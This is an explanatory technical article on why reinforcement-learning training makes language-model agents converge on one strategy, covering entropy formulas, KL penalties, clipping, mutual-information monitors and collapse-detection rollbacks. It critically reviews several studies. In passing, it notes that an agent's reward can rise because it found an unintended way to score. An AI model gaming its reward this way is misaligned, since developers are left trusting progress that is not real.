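Simpler checks were not good substitutes for measuring mutual information. Some runs produced output in the required format almost every time but still had low mutual information. Wang and colleagues examined reasoning length in eight training runs and found that it fell in all of them. They interpret this as a sign of template collapse, but one of the eight runs used their remedy for collapse, so shorter reasoning alone is weak evidence of it.

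### How much a correlation of 0.39 is worth

Wang and colleagues then compared runs with different training settings and calculated the rank correlation between each measure and task success. A rank correlation is +1 if the two rank the runs in the same order and −1 if they rank them in opposite orders. The correlation was +0.39 for mutual information and between −0.11 and −0.14 for the entropy measures.

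A correlation of 0.39 is modest. If mutual information and success are roughly normally distributed, the run with higher mutual information will be the more successful of two randomly chosen runs about 63 per cent of the time. The run with lower entropy will be the more successful about 54 or 55 per cent of the time. Mutual information is the better guide, but an operator who used it alone to decide which runs to stop would stop many good ones.

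Even 0.39 may be an overestimate. It is the highest value among several versions of the measure, and the highest of several estimates tends to be partly luck. It would also take about 26 independent runs to distinguish a rank correlation of 0.39 from zero at the usual 5 per cent level. Some of the runs used the researchers' filtering method, which tended to raise both mutual information and success, so part of the correlation may come from the filter. A monitor also has to detect when a single run is deteriorating, and a correlation across runs is only indirect evidence that it can.

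A separate set of experiments on Sokoban contains exceptions. The most successful of 12 configurations solved 45 per cent of puzzles at its peak but had the lowest retrieval accuracy, 36 per cent. The least successful peaked at 16 per cent and fell below 1 per cent at some point in training, yet it had the highest retrieval accuracy, 91 per cent. Across all 12, the published values give a rank correlation of about −0.16 between peak success rate and retrieval accuracy. Twelve configurations are too few to show that the true correlation is negative, but these cases are a strong argument against treating any fixed level of retrieval accuracy as safe.

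### The proposed cause

Wang and colleagues trace template collapse to prompts on which every attempt earns nearly the same reward. They divide each training update into two parts. The task part makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely. The regularisation part comes from terms that developers add to keep training stable, usually a penalty for drifting from the starting model and a bonus for high entropy. These terms apply to every attempt, whatever its reward.

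If all 16 attempts at a prompt earn the same reward, the task part of the update is zero and the whole update comes from regularisation. More generally, the paper proves that the average task part for a prompt cannot be larger than a constant times the standard deviation of its rewards, provided that the policy's sensitivity to its weights stays similar. Across six groups of prompts sorted by reward variance, the task part grew from the lowest-variance group to the highest, while the regularisation part stayed about the same size.

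GRPO can make the problem worse, because it divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. If half the attempts at a prompt score 0.50 and the other half 0.51, their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if they had scored 0 and 1. When a difference that small is due to chance, the update is large but doesn't help the model learn the task.

An entropy bonus can weaken the link between prompt and reasoning because it encourages varied reasoning within each prompt without encouraging different reasoning for different prompts. The mutual information between prompt and reasoning equals the total entropy of the reasoning minus its conditional entropy given the prompt, so it falls if conditional entropy rises more than total entropy.

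If the toy agent that picks the right tool instead flips a coin on a fifth of its questions, it still picks the right tool 90 per cent of the time, and its total entropy remains 1 bit. But its conditional entropy rises from 0 to 0.47 bits, so its mutual information falls by almost half, from 1 bit to 0.53.

The argument is weaker for the drift penalty. The starting model's reasoning presumably depends on the prompt to some extent, so staying close to that model should preserve the dependence. The paper proves a version of this, but the bound is too loose to give useful numbers. In its additional training curves, mutual information held steady in runs that used the drift penalty or entropy bonus as a deliberate intervention, but fell in the baseline. This is hard to reconcile with regularisation being the main cause of the decline.

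### Testing the cause by filtering prompts

If prompts with little variation in reward cause template collapse, leaving them out of training should help. Wang and colleagues ranked the prompts in each batch by reward variance and kept the smallest set that accounted for 90 per cent of the variance. In one Sokoban experiment, this kept an average of 3.2 prompts out of eight.

With PPO and the 3-billion-parameter model, peak success rose from 12.9 to 28.9 per cent on Sokoban and from 67.0 to 77.9 per cent on FrozenLake. It hardly changed on the mathematics problems (92.6 to 93.2 per cent) and stayed at 97.9 per cent on Countdown, where there was little room for improvement. The model that reads images gained the most, rising from 19.5 to 79.0 per cent on FrozenLake.

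The full comparison covers 40 combinations of task with algorithm, model or type of input. Filtering raised peak success in 30 of them, made no difference in two and lowered it in eight. Most losses were under one percentage point, and the largest was 3.0 points, for GRPO on FrozenLake. The size of the gains is uncertain, since four comparisons on Sokoban with the same 3-billion-parameter model gave improvements of about 8, 11, 16 and 20 points.

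Filtering works best when some prompts have much more reward variance than others. In two Sokoban set-ups where it helped, the standard deviation of the variances was 1.16 and 1.29 times their mean. In another GRPO run on FrozenLake, the ratio was only 0.33, and filtering cut success by 5.0 points, presumably because it discarded useful prompts. Filtering also became less useful as movement in FrozenLake became more random. Its advantage persisted up to 50 per cent randomness but had mostly disappeared by 80 per cent, since much of the variation in reward was then due to luck.

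A more direct test sorted the Sokoban prompts in each batch into quarters by reward variance and trained four models, each on one quarter.

| Quarter used for training | Success | Mutual information measure | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest variance | 21.1% | 0.95 | 2.02 |
| Second | 19.5% | 0.93 | 1.53 |
| Third | 10.7% | 0.81 | 1.41 |
| Lowest variance | 11.0% | 0.73 | 1.87 |

Mutual information fell at every step. Success also fell, except for a negligible rise at the end, and entropy did not match the pattern of either. This is good evidence that reward variance affects both learning and how much the reasoning depends on the prompt.

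Low success after training on prompts whose attempts all earn similar rewards is weak evidence that regularisation causes mutual information to fall. A model can learn little from such prompts, so success should be low with or without regularisation. A stronger test would train on the quarter of prompts with the lowest reward variance, with both regularisation terms (the entropy bonus and the drift penalty) switched off. If mutual information still fell, regularisation could not be the cause.

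In another experiment, Wang and colleagues kept all eight prompts instead of dropping some, but used only the eight best and eight worst attempts at each. Success rose from 12.9 to 16.8 per cent while their mutual information measure fell from 0.83 to 0.20, so an alarm based on that measure would have gone off despite the improvement.

### Actions in a robotic arm

Reid, Hafez and Nazeri (2025), in *Mutual Information Tracks Policy Coherence in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much an agent's actions depend on the situation. They trained an agent to control a robotic arm for 200,000 steps, sorted its states and actions into bins, and computed the mutual information between the two. The mutual information rose from 0.84 to 2.83 bits, while the entropy of the actions fell from about 8.3 to 6.68 bits. The average attempt shortened from about 450 steps to four.

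By the identity, conditional entropy fell from about 7.5 to 3.85 bits. The agent's behaviour became more concentrated overall, but it also came to depend much more on the state of the arm. Someone who saw only the fall in action entropy could have wrongly concluded that the agent had begun to treat every situation alike.

Reid and colleagues call the final policy nearly deterministic because the mutual information between states and actions equals 64 per cent of the entropy of the states. To measure how well states predict actions, it should be compared with the entropy of the actions, which gives 42 per cent. The remaining 3.85 bits of action entropy are equivalent to about 14 equally likely actions in each state. Binning may cause some of this variation, because two states that the policy treats differently can fall into the same bin.

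The researchers also added noise to the trained agent's inputs and outputs to imitate faulty sensors and motors. Mutual information between state and action hardly changed, falling by 0.058 bits with sensor noise and rising by 0.003 bits with motor noise. Measures that included the next state changed more. For example, mutual information between an action and the next state fell by 0.668 bits with sensor noise and 0.177 bits with motor noise. The agent was still responding to the readings it received, but the results of its actions were less predictable.

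These figures come from one representative run, although Reid and colleagues found similar patterns in four. Small changes are hard to interpret because mutual information computed from a sample is too high on average. For K situations, M actions and n independent observations, the excess is roughly (K − 1)(M − 1)/(2n) nats. For an operator with two task types, four tools and 300 calls, this is 0.005 nats. With 50 task types it is about 0.25 nats, enough to make an agent that ignores its tasks appear to adapt to them. To check for this, the operator can shuffle the actions randomly among the situations and recompute the mutual information, since any that remains is due to chance.

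A follow-up, *The Informational Cost of Agency* (Hafez, Reid and Nazeri, 2026), tested a different measure on 21 agents that control a simulated running robot. The measure is the mutual information between the state-action pair and the next state, divided by the sum of the entropies of the state, the action and the next state. In 168 trials with disturbances such as noisy observations, an alarm based on this and three related measures detected 89.3 per cent of disturbances, compared with 44.0 per cent for an alarm based on reward. The median delay was 42 observation windows, compared with 184 for the reward alarm. Four measures have more chances than one to trigger a false alarm, so the detection rates alone do not show which alarm is better. The agents' policies were fixed throughout, so the trials tested whether the alarm detects faults in sensors, motors or surroundings. A policy that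 was converging on one strategy might not trigger it.

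## Why training drives a policy towards one strategy

A policy learns from its own attempts, so if it uses one strategy more often than the others, more of its training data comes from that strategy, and the next update may make the strategy even more common. This feedback loop is the usual explanation of strategy convergence, but it requires a difference in success rates between strategies. Using a strategy more often produces more failures as well as more successes, and training discourages the failures just as it encourages the successes.

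### The loop in numbers

Suppose a model uses method A in 75 per cent of its attempts at a problem and method B in the rest, and both methods work half the time. A group of 16 attempts will contain, on average, 12 with A (six right, six wrong) and four with B (two right, two wrong). Under GRPO, each correct attempt in such a group gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong one gets −1. The advantages for A add up to zero, and so do those for B, so on average the shares don't change.

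If A works 60 per cent of the time instead, its advantages add up to about +0.6 and B's to −0.6. In general, the total for a strategy in one group is

n × p × (s − m) ÷ σ

where n is the number of attempts, p the strategy's share of them, s its success rate, m the average success rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. A positive total raises A's share, so the next group contains more attempts with A. The push weakens as B becomes rare. When A reaches 99 per cent, the total is only about 0.03. The last stage of convergence is therefore slow, and so is recovery, because a rare strategy that turns out to be better gets an equally weak push.

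Training can lead a policy to use one method more than another even when the two are equally good. In any one group, A may do better than B by luck, and the update then makes the policy use A more often. Nothing afterwards restores the balance, and because updates shrink as a method's share of attempts nears 0 or 1, shares that get close to either value tend to stay there.

The loop can also favour the wrong strategy. Suppose 20 per cent of attempts use a common method that works 60 per cent of the time, 2 per cent use a rare method that works 70 per cent of the time, and the other 78 per cent use poor methods that work 10 per cent of the time. The average success rate is 21 per cent, so both good methods are well above average. But the common method's attempts receive about eight times as much total advantage as the rare method's, because there are ten times as many of them. If the network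 kept a separate score for each strategy, the common method's score would rise eight times as fast, and the better method would fall further behind. By the time nearly all attempts use the common method, the average success rate is close to 60 per cent, and the rare method's margin over the average has shrunk from 49 points to 10.

Real networks do not keep a separate score for each strategy. The same weights handle every problem, so practice on one problem changes behaviour on others. Huang and colleagues derive a form of the loop that allows for this, and it covers GRPO, DAPO and GSPO (a variant that limits how far whole responses can change, instead of single tokens):

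change in a strategy's share ≈ learning rate × share × fitness + noise

A strategy's fitness is the average effect that updates from the whole training set have on it. A correct but specialised method can therefore have negative fitness and lose share even on the problems it suits, while a general method such as brute computation gains share. This may help explain how an agent comes to treat different tasks alike, a pattern that the previous section traced to prompts with little variation in reward.

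### How one update changes entropy

The same loop has a description in terms of entropy. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, work out how a small update changes the entropy of a policy's next action. If updates to different actions do not interact, the result is

change in entropy ∝ −Σ p² × A × (ln p + H)

where p is an action's probability, A is its advantage and H is the current entropy. The last bracket is positive for common actions and negative for rare ones. Entropy therefore falls when common actions have above-average rewards, in other words when probability and advantage vary together. Cui and colleagues (2025) gave an earlier version of this covariance account.

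The research agent's earlier tool shares (40 per cent search, 30 read, 20 code and 10 asking the user) show how the formula works. If search succeeds 60 per cent of the time and every other tool 50 per cent, search has an advantage of +0.06 and the others −0.04. The sum is 0.0042, so entropy falls. If asking the user has the 60 per cent success rate instead, the sum is −0.0014 and entropy rises. The better tool has the same ten-point lead in both cases, but entropy falls three times as fast in the first case as it rises in the second, because the formula gives common actions more weight. The rise is also temporary. If asking the user continues to succeed more often than the other tools, it becomes the common action and entropy starts to fall.

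Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, sort the possible updates into four cases.

| | In a correct answer | In a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Common token | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| Rare token | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

An action counts as common if its probability is above roughly exp(−H). For the research agent this threshold is 0.28, so search and reading are common. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) derive the same four cases in *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*. They tested the cases in training by controlling the updates to tokens with probabilities above 0.7 or below 0.3, and entropy moved in the predicted direction each time.

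Whether entropy falls overall depends on the balance of the four kinds of update. Updates that reduce entropy usually outweigh the rest, because most sampled tokens are common ones and a capable model's high-probability choices are more often right. Petrenko and colleagues point out that this happens even with algorithms that draw fresh attempts after every update. These algorithms reduce entropy more slowly than those that reuse old attempts, but a model will still lose entropy if the choices it makes most often are already the ones being rewarded.

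### Corrections to the covariance account

Hao and colleagues argue that Cui and colleagues' estimate is too crude to predict how the entropy of individual tokens changes, because it assumes that entropy is the same across all the questions in a batch. Their own estimate also accounts for clipping and the entropy at each position. They compared both estimates with the actual changes in token entropy during GRPO training of three models. The correlation was between 0 and 0.05 for the older estimate and between 0.39 and 0.42 for the new one. The rank correlation was at most 0.08 for the older estimate and between 0.61 and 0.72 for the new one.

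This is a clear improvement, although a correlation of 0.4 accounts for only about 16 per cent of the variation in a linear fit. Hao and colleagues call their estimate tight, partly because its mean squared error is below 0.001. But if the true changes are tiny, always guessing zero would also give a small error. The formula is better evidence for the direction of entropy change than for its size at a given token.

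Clipping also affects the four cases unevenly. With the usual limit of 20 per cent, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping stops the update. A token at 0.9 never reaches the limit, since rising to 1 would be an increase of only 11 per cent. The upper limit therefore restricts updates that make rare tokens in correct answers more likely, which are among the updates that raise entropy. DAPO raises the upper limit to 28 per cent for this reason. In Hao and colleagues' experiments, raising the upper limit slowed or reversed the fall in entropy, while loosening the lower limit made the fall worse.

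Rounding may cause some of the narrowing. Common training software stores the model's outputs in a 16-bit format called bfloat16. Petrenko and colleagues prove that rounding to this format makes the computed ratio of new to old probability too large on average. Updates that raise a token's probability then hit the upper limit too early, and updates that lower it hit the lower limit too late, which is the opposite of what DAPO does. The researchers recommend full precision for these calculations. They report that numerical fixes alone raised their model's score to 79 per cent on the standard test of AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps, and to 71 per cent on its harder test. A developer who sees entropy fall should therefore check the number format before attributing the fall to reinforcement learning itself.

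### A fitted law for entropy and performance

Cui and colleagues also fitted a curve that links a model's entropy to its performance. Chen and colleagues restate it as

R = −a exp(H) + b

where R is performance, H is policy entropy, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. Performance rises as entropy falls, and it reaches a ceiling of b − a when entropy is zero. The curve is nearly straight at the low entropies typical of language models. For a model that starts at 0.25 nats, halving the entropy gives 53 per cent of the total gain available. On this account, training exchanges entropy for performance at an almost constant rate until the entropy runs out.

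Entropy and performance both change as training proceeds, so a close fit within a run does not show that lower entropy causes better performance. The law also makes performance depend only on current entropy, but Petrenko and colleagues found that entropy earlier in training matters. In their runs, checkpoints with more accumulated entropy over training tended to have higher test accuracy, while runs that differed in entropy only during the last few steps performed about equally well. The constants a and b are therefore unlikely to hold for a run that controls entropy. The law is best read as a description of training without entropy control, where it roughly indicates how much improvement remains.

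A separate result that Chen and colleagues attribute to Shen helps to explain the ceiling. Without entropy control, the policy's gradient can be no larger than twice its entropy. As entropy approaches zero, the updates shrink, and the policy stops improving at roughly the point where it also loses the ability to switch to another strategy.

### A theorem that one strategy takes over

Entropy formulas of this kind apply to single actions, whereas Huang and colleagues try to prove that training drives a policy from several strategies towards one. They group attempts that respond alike to updates. For each attempt they take the gradient of its log-probability, which is the direction to move the weights to make that attempt more likely. The coupling between two attempts is the dot product of their gradients. Two attempts are neighbours if their coupling is positive and their couplings with every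 other attempt examined are nearly equal, to within 5 per cent of the largest coupling in the main comparison. Attempts belong to the same strategy only if they have exactly the same neighbours.

The last condition settles the earlier case in which A matches B and B matches C but A does not match C. A's neighbourhood is A and B, B's is all three, and C's is B and C. No two neighbourhoods are the same, so A, B and C count as three strategies. The rule always gives a definite answer, but it can split a gradual range of solutions into many strategies, and examining one more attempt can change the count.

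Huang and colleagues' main theorem states that, after a short initial period, a single strategy will hold nearly all the probability on a given question, with high probability, and will keep it for a long time. The theorem covers GRPO, DAPO and GSPO without a drift penalty, and it rests on several assumptions:

- The training and test questions come from the same distribution, and there are many of them.
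- Test accuracy stays strictly between 0 and 1.
- The software uses fresh attempts from the latest policy at each step.
- The learning rate is far below the clipping limit, and its inverse is much larger than the length of a response in tokens but much smaller than the cube of that length.

The last assumption is realistic. With a learning rate of one in a million and responses of 1,000 tokens, the inverse of the learning rate is a million and the cube of the length is a billion. The proof holds the couplings and the mix of attempts within each strategy fixed while the strategies' shares change. It then shows that a weighted total of the shares tends to rise as long as no strategy dominates, but cannot rise forever.

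The speed of the rise is less certain, because the proof shows that the tendency is upward but assumes that its size grows with the square of response length. Under that assumption, the time to concentration is on the order of 1 ÷ (learning rate × length²), or a logarithmic term if that is larger. With the numbers above, the first term is one update.

Measured convergence is far slower and less complete. The trained models in Yu and colleagues' comparison kept most of their variety of correct methods, and Lee and colleagues still found more than one approach per problem, on average, after GRPO. Both groups used judge models to count methods, so their categories may be broader or narrower than Huang and colleagues' strategies. But Huang and colleagues' comparison with human categories suggests that the two kinds of grouping are similar. If so, these results are hard to reconcile with near-total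 concentration after a few updates. The theorem supports a tendency towards one strategy, but it isn't a sound basis for predicting when, or whether, a particular run will get there.

### Whether accuracy must then collapse

Huang and colleagues pair this theorem with a lower bound on the number of strategies a model needs:

total strategies ≥ c × m × N^(P − γ)

N is the number of test questions, P is accuracy, and m is the smallest number of strategies the untrained model has for any question. The term γ is the chance that a strategy for one question gives the correct answer to another, and c depends on the rarest strategy's initial share.

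The derivation uses the identity from the previous section: total entropy equals mutual information plus conditional entropy. If questions have different answers, a correct answer identifies its question, so an accurate model's behaviour must carry much information about the question. This gives the factor N^(P − γ). The factor m comes from the variety of strategies within each question.

The proposed explanation of collapse is a flawed proof by contradiction. It argues that accuracy cannot hold up because, if it did, training would concentrate probability on one strategy, yet that accuracy would require many. These two results don't contradict each other, because training leaves one strategy per question, while the requirement for many strategies applies to the total across all questions.

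Suppose a test has 500 questions and the untrained model uses four equally common strategies on each. If answers don't overlap, 80 per cent accuracy requires about 185 strategies in total. A model with one strategy per question has 500, which is more than the accuracy requires. The same is true of AIME 2026, a 30-question mathematics competition used in the experiments, where 43 per cent accuracy requires about six strategies and a model with one per question has 30. A model that solved every quadratic equation with the quadratic formula would have converged completely and still be right every time.

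Two estimates in the proofs also conflict. To obtain the factor m, Huang and colleagues show that the policy hardly moves early in training. With a learning rate of one in a million and 1,000-token responses, its divergence from the starting shares is on the order of a millionth of a bit. But the concentration theorem covers the same period, and going from four equal strategies to one is a divergence of 2 bits. The two estimates use scales for a single update that differ by the square of the response length. Huang and colleagues interpret the conflict as the reason accuracy must fall, but it could equally mean that one of the estimates is wrong. Even if both were right, the theorem assumes only that accuracy is neither 0 nor 1, so a contradiction would not imply a fall from, say, 80 to 40 per cent.

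The experimental evidence for the bound is similarly weak. All the models tested, from 1.7 to 72 billion parameters, satisfied it, but a fully converged model could satisfy it too. A better test would track the number of strategies through a training run and check whether it dropped below the bound just before accuracy fell.

None of this casts doubt on the collapses themselves. Accuracy dropped abruptly late in training in two model families, with GRPO, DAPO, GSPO and two versions of GRPO with a divergence penalty. The exception was GPQA, a science test with four answer options per question, where concentration did not necessarily lead to collapse. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the overlap between answers, which makes γ close to 1 and the bound uninformative. That is consistent with their theory, but a single benchmark cannot rule out other explanations. The collapses may be due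 more to which strategy took over, or to numerical faults of the kind Petrenko and colleagues describe, than to how many strategies were left. Later sections discuss how Huang and colleagues probed collapsed models with prompts, and the warning index they propose.

### Why a drift penalty may not prevent convergence

If the drift penalty is β times the KL divergence of the policy from a reference policy (usually the starting model), the best policy has a simple form:

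π ∝ π_ref × exp(R ÷ β)

Training multiplies each strategy's starting share of the probability by a factor that depends on its reward R. Suppose two strategies start with equal shares, one earns 0.1 more reward on average, and β is 0.01. After training, the odds in favour of the better strategy are e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1, so it gets 99.995 per cent of the probability. Even if it had started with only 1 per cent, it would end with 99.6 per cent.

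A larger β preserves more of the weaker strategy, as the following shares for equal starting points and the same reward gap show.

| β | Better strategy | Weaker strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.995% | 0.005% |
| 0.05 | 88% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 73% | 27% |
| 1 | 52% | 48% |

A penalty strong enough to keep both strategies also holds back learning in general, because it applies equally when the weaker strategy is simply a mistake. No fixed penalty strength β suits every problem, because the reward gap between strategies varies from one problem to the next. Huang and colleagues prove that, for any fixed β, a large enough gap pushes nearly all the probability onto one strategy.

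The proof also covers the Jensen-Shannon divergence. That divergence never exceeds ln 2, so with β = 0.01 the penalty is at most 0.007, which is small next to a reward gap of 0.1. In the paper's experiments, GRPO with either penalty still collapsed on some tasks.

The penalty can still stop chance drift between strategies that earn exactly the same reward, because the formula keeps them in their original proportions. It may also slow training enough for the developer to stop before the policy reaches the end point that the formula describes.

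The direction of the KL penalty also matters. The usual penalty averages over what the current policy does, so it barely increases when the policy abandons a strategy it rarely uses. Reversing the KL divergence averages over what the reference policy does instead, so the penalty grows without limit as the probability of a strategy the reference policy uses approaches zero. In the same example with β = 0.01, the reversed penalty leaves the weaker strategy with a probability of nearly 5 per cent, about a thousand times as much as the usual penalty does. A larger reward gap would still push that probability towards zero, but much more gradually.

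### Interventions as tests of the mechanism

If updates to common tokens in correct answers cause the fall in entropy, changing those updates should change the fall. Hao and colleagues tested this by training one model only on its correct answers and another only on its wrong answers. The first lost entropy rapidly, while the second kept its entropy high. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because they changed the supposed cause and left the rest of the method alone.

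Training can lose entropy faster when a method gives larger advantages to tokens where the model is uncertain, even though this is meant to encourage exploration. Entropy rises or falls most at these tokens, so a larger advantage amplifies whichever change is already under way. In a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, once entropy had begun to decline, two such methods made it fall faster than ordinary GRPO did.

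Verma went through a similar sequence of remedies with the search agent described earlier, in five runs labelled v1 to v5.

| Run | Change | Effect on entropy |
|---|---|---|
| v1 | None | Fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps |
| v2 and v3 | Entropy bonus on all tokens | Rose far too high |
| v4 | Higher upper clipping limit | Not enough on its own |
| v5 | Selective clipping (Clip-Cov) | Swung with decreasing force and settled in a band |

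A uniform bonus rewards randomness everywhere, including at the many tokens where the model should be certain, such as the syntax of a tool call. Clip-Cov, a method from Cui and colleagues, instead blocks updates to a small number of tokens that contribute most to the covariance between probability and advantage. Its success where the uniform bonus failed suggests that a minority of tokens causes much of the fall in entropy, as the covariance account predicts. But these results come from one practitioner's runs on one small agent, and the order of success could be partly luck unless it holds across repeated runs with different random seeds. The results also concern token entropy, which can stay steady while a model loses strategies.

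Huang and colleagues' method, Mesh Learning, intervenes directly on strategies. A larger model writes four short descriptions of different approaches to each training problem, and the model in training attempts the problem with each one. An extra term in the objective compares how much more probable each approach's correct solutions have become since training began, and boosts the approaches that have gained less than the others.

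On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 81.6 per cent after ordinary GRPO. It scored the same when GRPO used the descriptions without the balancing term, and 86.8 per cent when the balancing term was added, so the descriptions alone do not explain the gain. On AIME 2026 the score rose from 43.3 to 56.7 per cent, but that is a difference of only about four problems out of 30. The results support the view that maintaining several strategies improves accuracy. They are less conclusive about why, since the balancing term also provides extra training on correct solutions and may simply make the updates more stable.

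### Collapse when there are no choices left

An agent can also end up with one course of action because it has no others available. Kujur (2026), in *A Structural Threshold in Decision Capacity Governs Collapse in Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, studied this case in Kuhn poker, a three-card game in which each player stakes one chip and can then pass or bet. A learning program played both sides for 20,000 hands. Halfway through, Kujur removed the first player's ability to bet.

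In one version the first player could never put in another chip, even to match a bet, so it had to pass and then fold. Its average result fell from −0.041 to −0.926 chips per hand because the opponent learned to bet every time and collect the stake. The loss was slightly less than a full chip per hand because the program still made 15 per cent of its moves at random. In another version the first player could not open with a bet but could still choose whether to match one. Its average result was −0.065, close to the −0.056 that perfect play by both sides would give.

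Much of the loss came from the opponent's learning. When Kujur stopped all learning at the moment of the rule change, the first player lost only 0.141 chips per hand, and it lost 0.228 against an opponent with a fixed equilibrium strategy. Restoring the missing actions returned results to normal.

Entropy bonuses made no measurable difference, as the result stayed between −0.923 and −0.927 across four bonus sizes, including zero. The first player had only one legal action at every decision, so no bonus could make its behaviour more varied. In the language-model experiments, the alternatives still existed but training had made them improbable, so changes to the updates could preserve them.

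As Kujur acknowledges, the severe loss in the extreme case is not surprising, because an adaptive opponent can always exploit a player with no choices. The finding that one remaining decision was enough to prevent this loss is more informative. How far it generalises depends on the value of the decision and how often it comes up, which was in about 47 per cent of hands here. Losing an option does not always hurt the player. Removing "cooperate" from a repeated prisoner's dilemma caused no collapse, because defection was already the equilibrium choice.

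A deployed agent would face the equivalent of the rule change if all its tools except search stopped working. Its log would then show only searches. The fall in entropy would look the same as one caused by training, but the remedy would be to repair the tools.

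## How to tell useful specialisation from harmful convergence

An operator who finds that an agent now does almost everything in one way may conclude that it is failing. The reasoning has four steps:

1. The agent's behaviour has become more concentrated.
2. It has therefore lost its other strategies.
3. It needs those strategies.
4. It is therefore failing, or soon will be.

Entropy and similar indices can show that an agent's behaviour has become more concentrated, but not that the agent has lost the ability to use other strategies. A model that solves only one quadratic equation in a thousand by factoring may still factor perfectly well when asked.

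An agent may also never need the strategy it has lost. A model can solve every quadratic equation with the quadratic formula alone, and an optimal policy can be deterministic, with the agent always taking the same action in a given state.

Convergence is useful specialisation when it maintains or improves performance on the tasks the agent is meant for. It is harmful when the agent loses abilities it needs or settles on a strategy its designers did not intend. Both definitions depend on the agent's purpose, so the developer has to decide which tasks are relevant before testing.

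Suppose a research agent can answer a type of question by searching, which works 80 per cent of the time, or by running code, which works 70 per cent of the time. The search tool is down for 5 per cent of questions. Three possible agents have the following success rates.

| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Splits its attempts evenly, and uses code when search is down | 74.8% |
| Always searches, but can use code when search is down | 79.5% |
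| Always searches, and can no longer use code | 76.0% |

The two agents that always search have identical logs as long as the search tool works, so no index of concentration can show which one can still fall back on code. That ability is worth 3.5 points. But even the agent that has lost it does better than the one that splits its attempts, provided search is down for less than about one question in 15.

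A developer can tell useful specialisation from harmful convergence by checking whether reward is still rising and whether the agent returns to other strategies when asked. The developer can also check whether the agent still solves as many problems as before when given many attempts, and how well it performs when its tasks or tools change.

### Whether reward is still rising

Reward is the quickest thing to check because the training software already records it. If entropy falls while reward rises, the agent is probably dropping less effective approaches, as in the runs where Verma found low entropy alongside useful sharpening. If entropy falls and reward stays flat, the agent is losing variety without any visible gain.

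Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Long-MDR*, built this comparison into the training of a research agent with 9 billion parameters. The agent searches the web, reads pages and inspects images, and by the end of training it could take up to 75 turns on a question. Tai and colleagues expect entropy to fall as an agent becomes more confident in useful behaviour. They call the fall a collapse only when it is sustained and coincides with a plateau in the quality of the agent's answers. The software checks two conditions:

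average entropy one window ago − average entropy now ≥ δ_H

|average score now − average score one window ago| ≤ δ_a

Each average covers a window of w updates, and both conditions must hold for P checks in a row. The developer chooses w, P and the two tolerances, δ_H and δ_a. The score is a judge model's rating of the final answer, from 0 to 1. It excludes the training reward's bonuses and penalties, such as a deduction of 0.1 for near-duplicate searches. Otherwise, an agent that had only learned to avoid a penalty would seem to be making progress.

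When the alarm goes off, the software restores the weights and optimiser state from the last checkpoint before the collapse. Training then resumes with a larger entropy bonus and a learning rate a quarter lower than at the start. In the main run, Tai and colleagues resumed from step 20 and continued to step 25. Entropy eventually recovered, and the agent scored higher than the one from the original run on BrowseComp-V³, a test of visual web browsing.

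The rollback is a useful test because an agent that has mastered its task also has low entropy and flat reward, so it would set off the same alarm as one that stopped exploring too soon. If the score passes its old plateau after the rollback, the agent had more to learn, but if it settles at the same level again, lack of exploration was probably not the obstacle. The test can be fairly quick, since collecting attempts took about 25 minutes per step for most of this run. Five extra steps would take just over two hours, plus the time for the updates.

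The evidence from the run itself is weak. The resumed agent scored 42.3 per cent with a limit of 75 turns, but the same checkpoint scored 35.7 per cent in the final evaluation, which had a limit of 50. Tai and colleagues specify a 75-turn limit only for the resumed run's score, so part of its lead over the original run may come from a longer limit. The rescue also changed both the entropy bonus and the learning rate, so it is hard to say which helped.

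A plateau is also hard to recognise in such a short run. Each step covers 32 questions. If the questions' average scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, the mean for one step is uncertain by about five percentage points, and the difference between two five-step means by about three. A real improvement of three points could therefore be mistaken for a plateau.

The trend that best shows whether convergence is harmful is the agent's performance on tasks outside the training set. Reward can rise even when convergence is harmful, because the agent may have found an unintended way to score, which the next section discusses, or may be losing abilities that the reward does not measure. Other training measures can also mislead. In another of Tai and colleagues' runs, a stronger model guided the agent throughout. The agent's entropy fell and its choices moved closer to the stronger model's, but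 its score on the validation questions declined.

### Whether other strategies return on request

The simplest way to find out whether a model can still use a rare strategy is to ask for it. A developer picks problems that several methods can solve, names one method in the prompt, such as factoring, and records how often the model follows the instruction and gets the right answer. The developer also has to run the test on the model from before training, to check that it had the ability to begin with. If factoring on request works 70 per cent of the time before training and 68 per cent afterwards, the model has kept the ability, even if it now rarely factors unprompted. A fall to 20 per cent would mean that it has largely lost the ability.

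Huang and colleagues probed collapsed models with prompts and report that distinct strategies became increasingly inaccessible, so they reject benign pruning as an explanation. If they are right, these models are like the research agent that can no longer use code. But the evidence in the paper's transcripts is more mixed.

A model trained with Mesh Learning, the strategy-balancing method from the previous section, used two methods across ten attempts to solve for the eighth term (243/625) of the sequence 125/9, 25/3, 5, 3. In three attempts it cancelled powers of 3 and 5 before multiplying, and in seven it multiplied everything out and then reduced the fraction. Attempts that used the same method were more than 95 per cent alike in wording. Token entropy was therefore probably very low, even though the model had kept both methods and the printed example of each is correct.

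The collapsed model multiplied everything out, then made a mistake in the final reduction and gave 9/25. Cancelling first might well have prevented this. But the mistake is not evidence that the model couldn't cancel first, and only a prompt asking it to do so would test that.

On a physics question about the decay of a pion, a subatomic particle, the collapsed model found the right answer, then derived it again in three ways, using the standard formulas for such decays, a non-relativistic approximation and four-vectors. It kept reopening points it had already settled and did not stop. Huang and colleagues describe this as a loss of focus and of the ability to finish.

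A model that fails to stop generating could lose accuracy even if it kept all its strategies. Huang and colleagues capped responses at 1,024 to 8,192 tokens, depending on the model and the test, and a response that reaches the cap without a final answer presumably counts as wrong. A developer who sees accuracy collapse should therefore check how many responses reached the cap before concluding that the model has lost strategies.

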